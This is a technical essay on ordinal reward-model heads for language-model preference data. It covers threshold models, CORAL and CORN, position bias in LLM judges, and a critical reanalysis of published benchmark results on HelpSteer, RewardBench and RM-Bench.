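Position could matter more when language models provide the grades. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bias of AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. When two responses were equally good, the judges favoured the second by an average of 0.165 on the log-odds scale, or odds of about 1.18 to 1. The bias varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, so if it is roughly normally distributed, nearly a third of judges favour the first response. Randomising the order would make the pooled thresholds symmetric, but each judge's bias would remain in the grades as noise.

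### Steps that are out of order

An ordered logit can also hide a problem with the grading scale. Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and compares each grade only with the one below it:

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the strictness of the rater and τₖ is the step into grade k. When θ − δ − α exceeds τₖ, grade k is more likely than grade k − 1. We would expect the steps to rise with the grade, since "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than "agree".

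Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the nine language models' ratings of 5,990 comments and found steps out of order for several questions. The steps were in order for four questions, including those on sentiment and respect. The questions on insult and status each had one step out of order. The steps had no consistent order for the questions on whether a comment dehumanises people, calls for violence or calls for genocide.

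The raters still agreed fairly well on some of these questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanisation, though only 0.547 for genocide. These figures come from a separate set of 70 comments, so they don't describe exactly the same ratings as the steps, but they suggest that a developer who checks only for agreement could miss the problem. The problem also occurs with human raters. In the human version of the scale, all three questions had already been reduced to two grades because that made the measurements work better.

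Steps are out of order when a grade is never the most likely choice. For example, three grades could have τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = −1, where τ₁ is the step into the middle grade and τ₂ is the step out of it. The middle grade is more likely than the bottom one only when a comment scores above 1, but the top grade is more likely than the middle one at any score above −1. At a score of 0, the probabilities of the bottom, middle and top grades are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. This could easily happen with a question about violence if raters treat it as yes-or-no and rarely use the grades in between.

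Cumulative thresholds can't be out of order, because the probability of "grade 2 or lower" can never be less than the probability of "grade 1 or lower". An ordered logit reproduces the same three probabilities with thresholds at −0.31 and 0.31, which look normal except that the middle band is only 0.63 wide. On a three-grade scale, the middle grade is never the most likely if its band is narrower than log 4, or about 1.39. With more grades, the limit depends on the neighbouring bands, so it is easier to plot the probability of every grade against the score and look for a grade that is never the most likely.

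The plot still assumes the ordered logit is correct. To check the steps themselves, a developer can freeze the scores and, for each pair of neighbouring grades, take only the responses with those grades and find the score at which the two are equally common. If this score doesn't rise from one pair to the next, at least one grade isn't working as a separate level.

### Reading a narrow or a wide band

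If a band is narrow, annotators rarely choose that grade, even for the responses that suit it best. They may not be able to tell it apart from its neighbours, in which case merging it with one of them loses little. But a band can also be narrow because annotators place it differently. If one annotator's "slightly better" runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 1 to 2, each may use the grade consistently, but it will look unreliable in the pooled data. Merging grades would then be a mistake, because the distinction is real for each annotator. Fitting separate thresholds for each annotator, where each has given enough grades, would show whether annotators can't distinguish the grade or just place it differently.

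A wide band may also mean either that annotators recognise the grade very reliably or that the grade covers a large range of quality. For example, "better" would cover a large range if annotators used it both when one response explains a step more clearly and when the other response misses the step entirely. The threshold gap can't separate these explanations because it is the ratio of the grade's range to the noise in the ratings. Repeated ratings of the same pairs would help, since they measure the noise directly.

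The gap doesn't measure how much the difference matters in either case. If the band for "better" is twice as wide as the band for "slightly better", moving a response across it doesn't necessarily do users twice as much good. The agreement audit by Khorasani and colleagues supports using the strength labels, but it doesn't establish how far apart they are either.

A developer who wants to rely on the spacing should first check that it is stable by refitting the head with several seeds and a weaker penalty, and then separately on closely matched and badly matched pairs. If the ratios stay similar, they probably reflect how annotators use the grades. If they change with the mix of pairs, the thresholds partly reflect the dataset, and the developer shouldn't reuse them on another dataset.

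## What can replace the assumption when it fails?

The mildest way to relax proportional odds is to keep one latent score and let only the thresholds or the noise vary. The most drastic is to drop the score and predict the probability of each grade directly.

In the table, h is the network's final representation of a response, a list of d numbers, and the score is the weighted sum s = w·h. K is the number of grades, A is the number of annotators, τ(x) is the amount of noise on prompt x, and v is a list of p features that the developer has named, such as length. The last column gives the number of parameters in the head when K = 5, d = 4,096, A = 100, and p = 3.

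| Head | Formula | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s) | d + K − 1 | 4,100 |
| Annotator thresholds | P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζₐₖ − s) | d + A(K − 1) | 4,496 |
| Prompt noise scale | P(z ≤ k) = σ((ζₖ − s)/τ(x)) | 2d + K − 1 | 8,196 |
| Partial proportional odds | P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s − cₖ·v) | d + (p + 1)(K − 1) | 4,112 |
| Separate slopes | P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − wₖ·h) | (d + 1)(K − 1) | 16,388 |
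| Free distribution | P(z = k) proportional to exp(wₖ·h + cₖ) | (d + 1)(K − 1) | 16,388 |

Annotator thresholds and a noise scale still leave one score per response, which can serve as the reward. If features can have different effects at different thresholds, no single number orders every pair of responses. The last two heads have the same number of parameters because one of the free distribution's five outputs is redundant. But the free distribution is an ordinary classifier and ignores the order of the grades, so swapping the labels 2 and 5 throughout the data would not change how well it fits.

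### Thresholds for each annotator

Separate thresholds suit annotators who agree about quality but use the grades differently. In the earlier example of two annotators with upper thresholds of 1 and 4, this head would fit both exactly. Training it requires a record of who gave each grade and enough grades from each person. If an annotator has never awarded a 5, the data show only that their top threshold is high.

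A simpler version gives each annotator only two parameters, one that shifts all the thresholds and one that spreads them out. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, does something similar in a Bradley-Terry model. Each annotator has an offset between −3 and 3 and a slope between 0.5 and 2, and a penalty discourages extreme values. These parameters account for individual habits during training and are not used in the final probabilities. A reward model could also discard them after training, since the score doesn't depend on the annotator.

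### A noise scale for each prompt

Dividing by τ(x) lets the model predict more 1s and more 5s on noisy prompts, which an ordered logit can't do. The division has to cover the thresholds as well as the score. If a developer divides only the score, the log odds of exceeding threshold k become s/τ(x) − ζₖ. This is still an ordered logit, because the network could have output s/τ(x) directly as its score.

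Khorasani and colleagues tried both placements of the scale in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used fixed margins instead of thresholds. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter policy beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons when the scale divided both the reward difference and the margin, and in 53.3% when it divided only the reward difference. The order reversed for a 1-billion-parameter policy, which won 55.9% and 56.9% respectively, so neither placement is clearly better in practice.

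The scale is hard to estimate. Win-or-lose labels can't determine it, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that even known margins determine it only under certain conditions. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The first two margins add up to the third, so changes in the three rewards can cancel out any change in the scale. If A beats C by 3 instead, changes in the rewards can't cancel it out. But most HelpSteer3 prompts have only one pair of responses, which is never enough to determine the scale.

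Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They first train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each policy to compute reward differences on the prompts it hasn't seen. The network then learns a scale between 0.5 and 2 from how far these differences exceed or fall short of the margins.

The learned scale seemed to help. In a version that also divides each response's reward by its length, the 8-billion-parameter policy won 65.3% of matchups with DPO, compared with 56.6% when the scale was fixed at 1. A reward model judged the responses, and the experiments used a single random seed.

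It's less clear that the network learned how noisy the annotators were. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, without the correction for length, a prompt whose responses vary more in length gets a larger scale even if nothing else differs. They also show that two prompts with identical data can get different scales.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) learn a single distribution of sensitivity to reward differences (the inverse of the noise) for all comparisons, regardless of prompt, and average the win probability over it. In an ordinal head, this would only replace the logistic function with another link. The average of σ(β(ζₖ − s)) over β still depends only on ζₖ − s, so the score would still shift every threshold equally. Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points over DPO with one small model, but when Khorasani and colleagues reproduced the method on HelpSteer3, their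 8-billion-parameter policy won only 48.1% of comparisons with DPO.

### Effects that differ between thresholds

Partial proportional odds gives a few named features their own coefficient at each threshold and keeps the shared score for everything else. For the memorable analogy that tripled the odds of a 5, the coefficient would be log 3, or about 1.10, at the top threshold and zero at the others. The developer can pick the features using the test described earlier, or give every feature both a shared coefficient and threshold-specific ones, with a penalty that keeps the threshold-specific coefficients near zero unless the data support nonzero values.

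Separate slopes for each threshold extend this freedom to the whole representation, so a head for five grades computes four scores. A head for comparisons with seven symmetric grades computes three rewards. The first predicts whether a response wins at all, the second whether it is at least "better", and the third whether it is "much better". A response could score higher than its rival on the first reward and lower on the third.

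Free slopes can also produce negative probabilities. In the running example, the response gets a grade above 3 with probability 0.450, and the analogy raises its probability of a 5 from 0.154 to 0.354. Suppose an elegant closing line triples the odds of a 5 again while leaving the probability of a grade above 3 unchanged. A response with both features would then get a 5 with probability 0.622 and a grade above 3 with probability 0.450, so grade 4 would have a probability of −0.172.

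Okuno and Harada prove that this problem is unavoidable if the features can take any value. The log odds at each threshold are a linear function of the features, and lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. The lines avoid crossing only if their slopes are equal, which is what the proportional odds assumption requires.

Their own model, the neural non-proportional odds model, guarantees valid probabilities only within a chosen distance of the origin. It has the form

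log odds(z ≤ u) = a(u) + b(u)·v

where a(u) rises with the threshold u, and a small neural network computes the coefficients b(u). The network's input is the threshold, not the text, and the features enter linearly. After each training step, the algorithm checks how quickly b(u) can change compared with a(u), and shrinks the network's weights if the probabilities might cross inside the region. In the example, the two extra coefficients could add up to no more than 1.5, the gap between the top two thresholds. If they were equal, each feature could multiply the odds of a 5 by at most 2.1.

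The method has two drawbacks for reward models. First, Okuno and Harada point out that with many features, their condition forces the coefficients to be nearly constant. Applying it to 4,096 numbers would therefore give something close to an ordered logit, so it is better suited to a handful of named features. Second, the method works best on continuous outcomes. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and two features whose effects varied by threshold, the mean squared error for the first coefficient was 0.066 with continuous outcomes. Rounding the outcomes to seven grades raised it to 0.516, the same as for the ordered logit, and adding random noise to the rounded grades lowered it to 0.116. A conventional model with separate slopes and a penalty on differences between neighbouring thresholds had an error of 0.174 on the rounded grades.

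Kook and colleagues avoid crossing without limiting the inputs. Their most flexible network transforms its outputs so that the thresholds for each input stay in order.

### CORAL and CORN

Many neural ordinal heads turn the grades into a series of yes-or-no questions. With five grades, the network predicts whether the grade is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. In a 2016 version called OR-NN, each question has its own weights, so the head has separate slopes and can give a grade above 3 a higher probability than a grade above 2, which is inconsistent.

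CORAL, which Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka introduced in 2020, makes the questions share their weights and gives each one only its own constant:

P(z > k) = σ(w·h + bₖ)

If we write −ζₖ for bₖ, this is the ordered logit, so CORAL prevents crossing by keeping the proportional odds assumption. Its loss adds up the log losses of the four questions, so it is the all-threshold loss described earlier, applied to ratings.

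Shi, Cao and Raschka (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities*, removed the sharing with a head called CORN. Each output now answers a conditional question, such as how likely a grade above 3 is, given that the grade is above 2. Multiplying the answers gives the cumulative probabilities:

P(z > k) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot rise from one threshold to the next. For the response with a score of 0.8, the four factors are 0.943, 0.834, 0.573 and 0.343. CORN can represent the analogy exactly by raising the last factor to 0.786 and leaving the others unchanged.

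Each factor trains only on the responses that reached its level, so the last one learns only from responses graded 4 or 5. Shi and colleagues tested this restriction by training every factor on all the data instead. The average error rose on three of four datasets, for example from 0.43 to 0.68 grades on image beauty ratings, and fell slightly on the fourth.

The main experiments predicted people's ages from two sets of face photographs, MORPH-2 and AFAD, and one of 16 levels from a table of numbers called Fireman. The figures are average absolute errors, in grades, over five runs.

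| Head | MORPH-2 | AFAD | Fireman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.73 | 3.28 | 0.80 |
| OR-NN | 3.13 | 2.85 | 0.76 |
| CORAL | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.82 |
| CORN | 2.98 | 2.81 | 0.76 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that dropping the shared weights improves performance substantially. The error does fall by 6% to 7% on AFAD and Fireman, but CORAL and CORN are practically tied on MORPH-2. They also describe CORAL as noticeably worse than OR-NN on both face datasets, but in the table CORAL does better on MORPH-2.

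Another disadvantage of CORN for graded comparisons is that its chain runs from the lowest grade to the highest, and reversing it gives a different model. Swapping the two responses could therefore change the predicted strength of the preference as well as its direction. An ordered logit with symmetric thresholds doesn't have this problem.

### A comparison on text

Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025), in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, compared these heads by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the difficulty of multiple-choice questions. The RACE++ dataset has three levels, from middle school to university, and 100,568 training questions. ARC has seven levels, from grade 3 to grade 9 in American schools, and 2,293 training questions after Thuy and colleagues removed some from the two most common levels. Their own head, OrderedLogitNN,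 is an ordered logit on top of the network.

Their metric, the balanced discrete ranked probability score, compares the predicted P(z ≤ k) at each threshold with the truth, which is 0 or 1, and adds up the squared differences, so lower is better. If the response with a score of 0.8 really had grade 4, the metric would be 0.057² + 0.214² + 0.550² + 0.154², or about 0.38. Putting all the probability on grade 3 would give 1. The average gives every grade equal weight, however rare it is.

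| Head | RACE++ | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| OrderedLogitNN | 0.130 | 0.674 |
| CORN | 0.127 | 0.725 |
| OR-NN | 0.131 | 0.722 |
| Classifier | 0.133 | 0.720 |
| Scalar regression | 0.167 | 1.030 |
| CORAL | 0.201 | 0.963 |

CORAL and OrderedLogitNN both use shared weights, compute the probabilities with the same formula and make the same proportional odds assumption, yet OrderedLogitNN came first on ARC and CORAL came fifth. Shared weights therefore can't explain CORAL's poor results, although Thuy and colleagues attribute the results to them.

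The likely cause is how CORAL was trained. Thuy and colleagues started OrderedLogitNN's thresholds at positions that made every level equally likely, and gave them a learning rate 100 times the network's. They don't mention similar adjustments for CORAL. If CORAL's thresholds started close together and barely moved, they would leave almost no room for the middle levels. This fits CORAL's results on ARC, where it predicted only grades 3 and 9.

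CORAL aside, the results are fairly encouraging for proportional odds. The ordered logit did about as well as the heads that relax the assumption on RACE++, the larger dataset, and better than them on ARC, the smaller one. Thuy and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, but the amount of data may matter as much, since separate weights for every level are harder to estimate from ARC's 2,293 questions. HelpSteer2-Preference, with 8,677 training pairs, is closer in size to ARC than to RACE++.

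### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, has no thresholds. It prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. The method takes the model's next-token probabilities for the nine digits, instead of having it write out a rating, and rescales them to add up to one. This adds no parameters, and it takes only one pass through the network because each digit is a single token. Without the proportional odds assumption, a feature can raise the chance of a 9 without changing the chance of a 1.

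Training uses pairs with a winner. The model treats the two ratings as independent random draws and computes the probability that the preferred response's rating is higher:

P(preferred > other) = Σᵢ p(preferred = i) × P(other < i)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. For example, the model might predict these ratings:

| Rating | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
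| Other response | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The preferred response wins with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.71, ties with probability 0.23, and loses with probability 0.06. Ties count against the model, so training pushes the distributions apart. Moving 0.1 of the preferred response's probability from 7 to 8 raises the chance of a win by 0.03, because the other response gets a 7 with probability 0.3.

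Although the distributions can represent a split among annotators, the model may not learn from winner labels which response is divisive. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The loss is lowest when A wins with probability 0.6, B wins with probability 0.4 and ties never happen. The model can achieve this by giving B a 5 every time and splitting A's ratings between 9 and 1. It can do equally well by giving A a 5 every time and splitting B's ratings. Unless the responses also appear in other comparisons, the data don't favour either solution.

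Winner labels also don't determine where on the scale a pair belongs, since a model that is certain of ratings 6 and 5 gets the same zero loss as one that is certain of 9 and 1. Region flooding addresses this with an extra label of good, normal or bad for each response. In a first version, the loss counts only combinations of ratings inside the labelled regions, such as 7 to 9 for a good preferred response and 1 to 3 for a bad rejected one. But all of these combinations rank the preferred response higher, so moving its rating from 7 to 9 doesn't reduce the loss. Flooding adds neighbouring combinations until the permitted area forms a triangle, which restores the incentive to push the ratings apart. Removing the flooding step lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on tasks with checkable answers.

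The models start from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and train on about 130,000 pairs. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four benchmarks. PPE-P tests agreement with human preferences, PPE-C tests whether the model picks correct answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | RewardBench | PPE-P | PPE-C | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
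| Winner labels | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| With region flooding | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

The best earlier model in the paper's comparison, GPT-4o, averaged 71.3. Region flooding helped on both PPE tests and hurt on the other two. The paper blames noisy quality labels, most of which came from GPT-4o with some manual correction. With labels from human experts on role-playing conversations, flooding raised the overall score from 64.3 to 65.4. A Bradley-Terry model scored 63.5 on the same data, or 64.2 when its loss gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality. Most of the advantage over a well-chosen Bradley-Terry loss therefore came from flooding rather than from predicting a distribution. (The paper also reports better calibration with flooding.)

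Replacing the model's loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter network lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The paper takes this as evidence for treating reward as an ordinal variable. But both versions were trained only on which response won, so the original loss's advantage didn't come from graded labels. Some of it may come from expressing ratings as digits, since a language model has already learned roughly what a rating of 8 means, while a new scalar head would have to learn its scale from scratch. The paper doesn't test an ordered logit, so the result doesn't show that dropping the thresholds was an improvement.

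### Turning a distribution into a reward

A free distribution doesn't supply the single number that reinforcement learning needs. Comparing the distributions directly may not even give a consistent ranking. Suppose three responses have the following ratings, each with probability one third:

| Response | Possible ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

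A gets a higher rating than B in five of the nine combinations, B gets a higher rating than C in five, and C gets a higher rating than A in five. The model's training rule ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences.

The developer has to choose another rule. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model uses the average rating, which gives these three responses the same score. A developer who wants to avoid terrible answers might prefer C. Averaging also brings back scalar regression's assumption that the ratings are equally spaced.

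## Do ordinal heads rank responses more accurately?

Ordinal heads may rank responses slightly better than the older ways of using strength grades, but the evidence is limited and doesn't show any advantage over scalar regression.

Ordinal heads have no obvious advantage in ranking responses, because in an ordered logit the response with the higher score ranks higher wherever the thresholds lie. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward is good enough. An ordinal head can therefore improve the ranking only if learning from grades gives the network a better score. This is plausible because the head can learn from ties, which Bradley-Terry training usually discards. For most grades, its loss also pushes two responses apart only as far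 as the grade suggests, which might reduce overfitting.

### The main benchmark

Afsharrad and colleagues compared three ordinal heads with three heuristics: the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They trained all six separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from each of three open language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B). This produced 36 reward models, each trained once.

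The models were tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, and a reward model passes a task if it scores the better of two responses higher. The overall score is the average of four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, and in its hard pairs the worse response has the more polished style. Guessing would score about 50% on either benchmark.

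The table averages each method's accuracy (%) over the six combinations of language model and dataset.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold loss | 75.3 | 60.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 66.8 |

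The symmetric head is about 2 points ahead of the scaled and margin losses and 4 points ahead of soft labels. But which of these three heuristics is best varies by setting. Compared with the best heuristic in each setting, the symmetric head is ahead in 7 of 12 comparisons, with an average lead of only 0.2 points. Individual results range from 4.1 points ahead to 3.9 points behind.

A developer who must choose one method in advance should look at the averages, because they can't know which heuristic will suit their model. A developer who can train all three heuristics and keep the best one should expect little from switching to an ordinal head. However, picking the best heuristic by its test score overstates how well the heuristics perform, since the highest of three noisy scores is partly luck. When the best of three is used for both sides, the ordinal heads win 8 times out of 12 and lead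 by an average of 0.5 points.

The tuning favoured the ordinal heads. Afsharrad and colleagues chose the threshold penalty separately for each model and dataset, but they list no similar search for the margins, weights or soft labels.

One of the seven wins also depends on a number that may be wrong. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the symmetric head's total on RM-Bench is 67.6%, ahead of the scaled loss at 67.3%. But the symmetric head's scores on easy, normal and hard pairs average 64.3%, and in nearly every other row this average matches the total. If the error is in the total, the symmetric head wins 6 of 12 and trails the best heuristic by 0.1 points on average, instead of leading it.

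It is also unclear what the symmetric head does better. On RM-Bench, its lead comes from safety, where the head averaged 82.2%, compared with 77.7% for the margin loss and 75.1% for the scaled loss. But all three scored about 77% on RewardBench's safety tasks. On RewardBench, the lead comes mostly from reasoning, where the head scored 73.1%, compared with 64.6% for the margin loss and 70.0% for the scaled loss. But all three scored about 53% on RM-Bench's maths and code tasks. A real improvement in judging safety or reasoning should show up on both benchmarks.

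The other two ordinal heads did worse on average than the margin and scaled losses, even though they also learn their thresholds. Learning the thresholds is therefore not enough to improve the ranking, and the symmetry constraint appears to matter more.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

Afsharrad and colleagues used a single seed, but one of their experiments gives a rough idea of the variation. They retrained the symmetric head on Llama and HelpSteer2 after corrupting some of the grades with either "systematic shift" noise, which moves a grade one step up or down, or random noise, which replaces it with any of the seven grades.

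| Grades corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RM-Bench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With shifted grades, the RewardBench score varies between 80.8% and 84.6% without a trend, and it is highest when the noise applies to every grade. The reasoning score falls from 80.4% to 72.6% at 75% corruption, then rises to 88.1% at 100%. The extra corruption seems unlikely to have improved the model's reasoning, so most of these differences are probably variation between runs.

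If the shifts make no real difference, the five runs are effectively repeats, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on RewardBench and 1.1 on RM-Bench. The difference between two single runs on RewardBench would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The symmetric head and the best heuristic differ by at least that much in four of their six RewardBench comparisons, with each scoring higher in two.

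Averaging over six models reduces this noise. If the six combinations of model and dataset are treated as independent, the symmetric head's lead of 2.0 points over the margin loss has a standard error of about 0.6, so it is probably not luck. Its leads over the scaled loss and soft labels are about two standard errors each, which is weaker evidence given that the symmetric head was the best of three ordinal variants.

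Afsharrad and colleagues instead conclude from the shifted-label results that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. But the shifts are equally likely to go up or down, so there is no constant bias to absorb. A better test would shift every grade in the same direction, or move every grade away from zero to imitate annotators who exaggerate.

The shifts also never reverse a winner. "Slightly better" can become a tie or "better", but not "slightly worse". The result suggests that the ranking depends mainly on which response won and only weakly on the exact grade, which is a reason to expect modest gains from modelling grades carefully.

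Random noise reverses some winners, but fewer than the number of grades it replaces. A random grade has the wrong sign three times out of seven, so replacing half the grades reverses about 21% of the pairs that had a winner. Accuracy falls fairly slowly, as Afsharrad and colleagues point out. But they corrupted the labels only for the ordinal head, so the experiment doesn't show that the ordinal head tolerates noise better than Bradley-Terry does.

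### Plain Bradley-Terry and scalar regression

The benchmark tables leave out the two most common alternatives, plain Bradley-Terry and scalar regression. Afsharrad and colleagues report plain Bradley-Terry only in a separate count of errors on RewardBench, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. Bradley-Terry misranked 433 pairs, and the symmetric head misranked 282, usually by smaller margins.

The error count behind the 35% reduction is hard to reconcile with the main results. The ordinal head's 282 errors on 2,985 tasks mean an accuracy of 90.6%, but the same configuration scored 84.3% in the main table. By the same count, plain Bradley-Terry was 85.5% accurate, which is higher than every RewardBench average in the main table. The main table's equal weighting of the four categories doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinal head scored only 80.4% on reasoning, the largest category.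 The two models in the count can still be compared with each other, but only from one run of each.

Wang and colleagues compared regression with Bradley-Terry on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained the regression model on the HelpSteer2 ratings and the Bradley-Terry model on 6,766 graded comparisons of the same responses. They also tried training with regression first and then with a Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives RewardBench scores.

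| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry variant are practically tied, since the sampling error from 2,985 tasks is about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations, including preference strength.

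The strength grades helped only with the scaled loss. This loss gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner, where annotators agree more, so some of its benefit may come from cleaner labels and not from information about how far apart the responses are. The margin loss, which uses strength as a distance, scored the same as plain Bradley-Terry.

The combined model's score of 93.7 shows that ratings and comparisons can complement each other. Because the model learned from both sets of labels, its score doesn't show that one head is better. Of the three losses, only the scaled one improved on the regression model that training started from.

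### Why did regression win so easily on smaller models?

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, got a very different result. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using the same HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons. Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, by an average of 13 points.

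The most likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry training went badly. RewardBench's chat category is easy, and nearly all the regression models scored around 90% or higher on it, but the Bradley-Terry models scored between 51% and 91%. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry.

One of the 40 models, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, is the version of Llama that Afsharrad and colleagues used, so its results can be compared with theirs.

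| Head | Trained by | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | Afsharrad and colleagues | 84.3 |
| Scalar regression | Ahrabian and colleagues | 84.2 |
| Margin | Afsharrad and colleagues | 80.2 |
| Scaled | Afsharrad and colleagues | 75.7 |
| Soft label | Afsharrad and colleagues | 72.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Ahrabian and colleagues | 62.1 |

The margin loss differs from plain Bradley-Terry only by a constant for each grade, and the two scored the same in the 70-billion-parameter experiment. An 18-point gap between them is therefore more likely to come from differences in training than from the loss. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry for one pass through the data, or about 106 updates, while Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes, or nearly 1,100 updates.

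The regression models had several advantages. They trained for two passes and learned from ratings of helpfulness and other attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. Ahrabian and colleagues combined the attributes using the weights that best predicted held-out preferences, so the regression models benefited from some of the comparison data too. The extra attributes may not have helped much, though, because Wang and colleagues got a slightly better score from helpfulness alone (93.0) than from all five attributes (92.4).

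Ties can't explain why the two studies disagree, since both removed them from the Bradley-Terry data. Removing them could still account for part of regression's advantage within each study, because regression can learn from two responses with the same rating.

The gap may depend on model size, but not in a simple way. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that it narrows for stronger models, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters, but it didn't narrow steadily in their own results. It was smallest for models under 1 billion parameters, where both methods did badly, and largest for Falcon3-10B, the biggest model they tested, at 85.9 compared with 57.7.

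In the result most relevant to ordinal heads, regression scored 84.2 and the symmetric head 84.3 on the same language model. The labels and training differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it gives no reason to think an ordinal head ranks responses better than scalar regression, even though regression assumes equal spacing.

### Finer labels and ties

Liu and colleagues tested whether finer labels help, using the soft-label loss with fixed values instead of learned thresholds. They simulated annotators with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, converting its reward difference for each of about 77,000 response pairs into a probability that one response is better. They then drew labels with two, three or five levels so that the average label matched this probability. They also tried the probability itself as the label.

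The experiments used two small models, Llama with 1 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, each trained five times on each kind of label. A repeat of the Llama experiment used a hinge loss, which stops pushing two rewards apart once they differ by a fixed amount. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama | Gemma | Llama, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 | 75.8 |
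| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 | 78.0 |

Finer labels improved ranking accuracy. With the soft-label loss, going from two levels to five added 4.3 points for Llama, 3.5 of which came from adding the third level. For Gemma, nearly all of the gain came from the third level. With the hinge loss, the gain was only 0.8 points, about half of it from the third level. On new pairs from the training dataset, the differences were at most about half a point.

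The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of finer labels. If a response has a 0.65 probability of being better, which is typical of these data, a two-level label has the wrong winner 35% of the time. A three-level label is a win with probability 0.3 and a tie with probability 0.7, so it never has the wrong winner. With human grades, reducing "slightly better" to a win discards the strength of the preference but keeps the same winner, so it adds no reversals for finer labels to remove.

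The simulation also gave each label the right value by construction. This may be why soft labels worked well here but were the weakest method in the main benchmark, where the values were guesses.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, new pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, new pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
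|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

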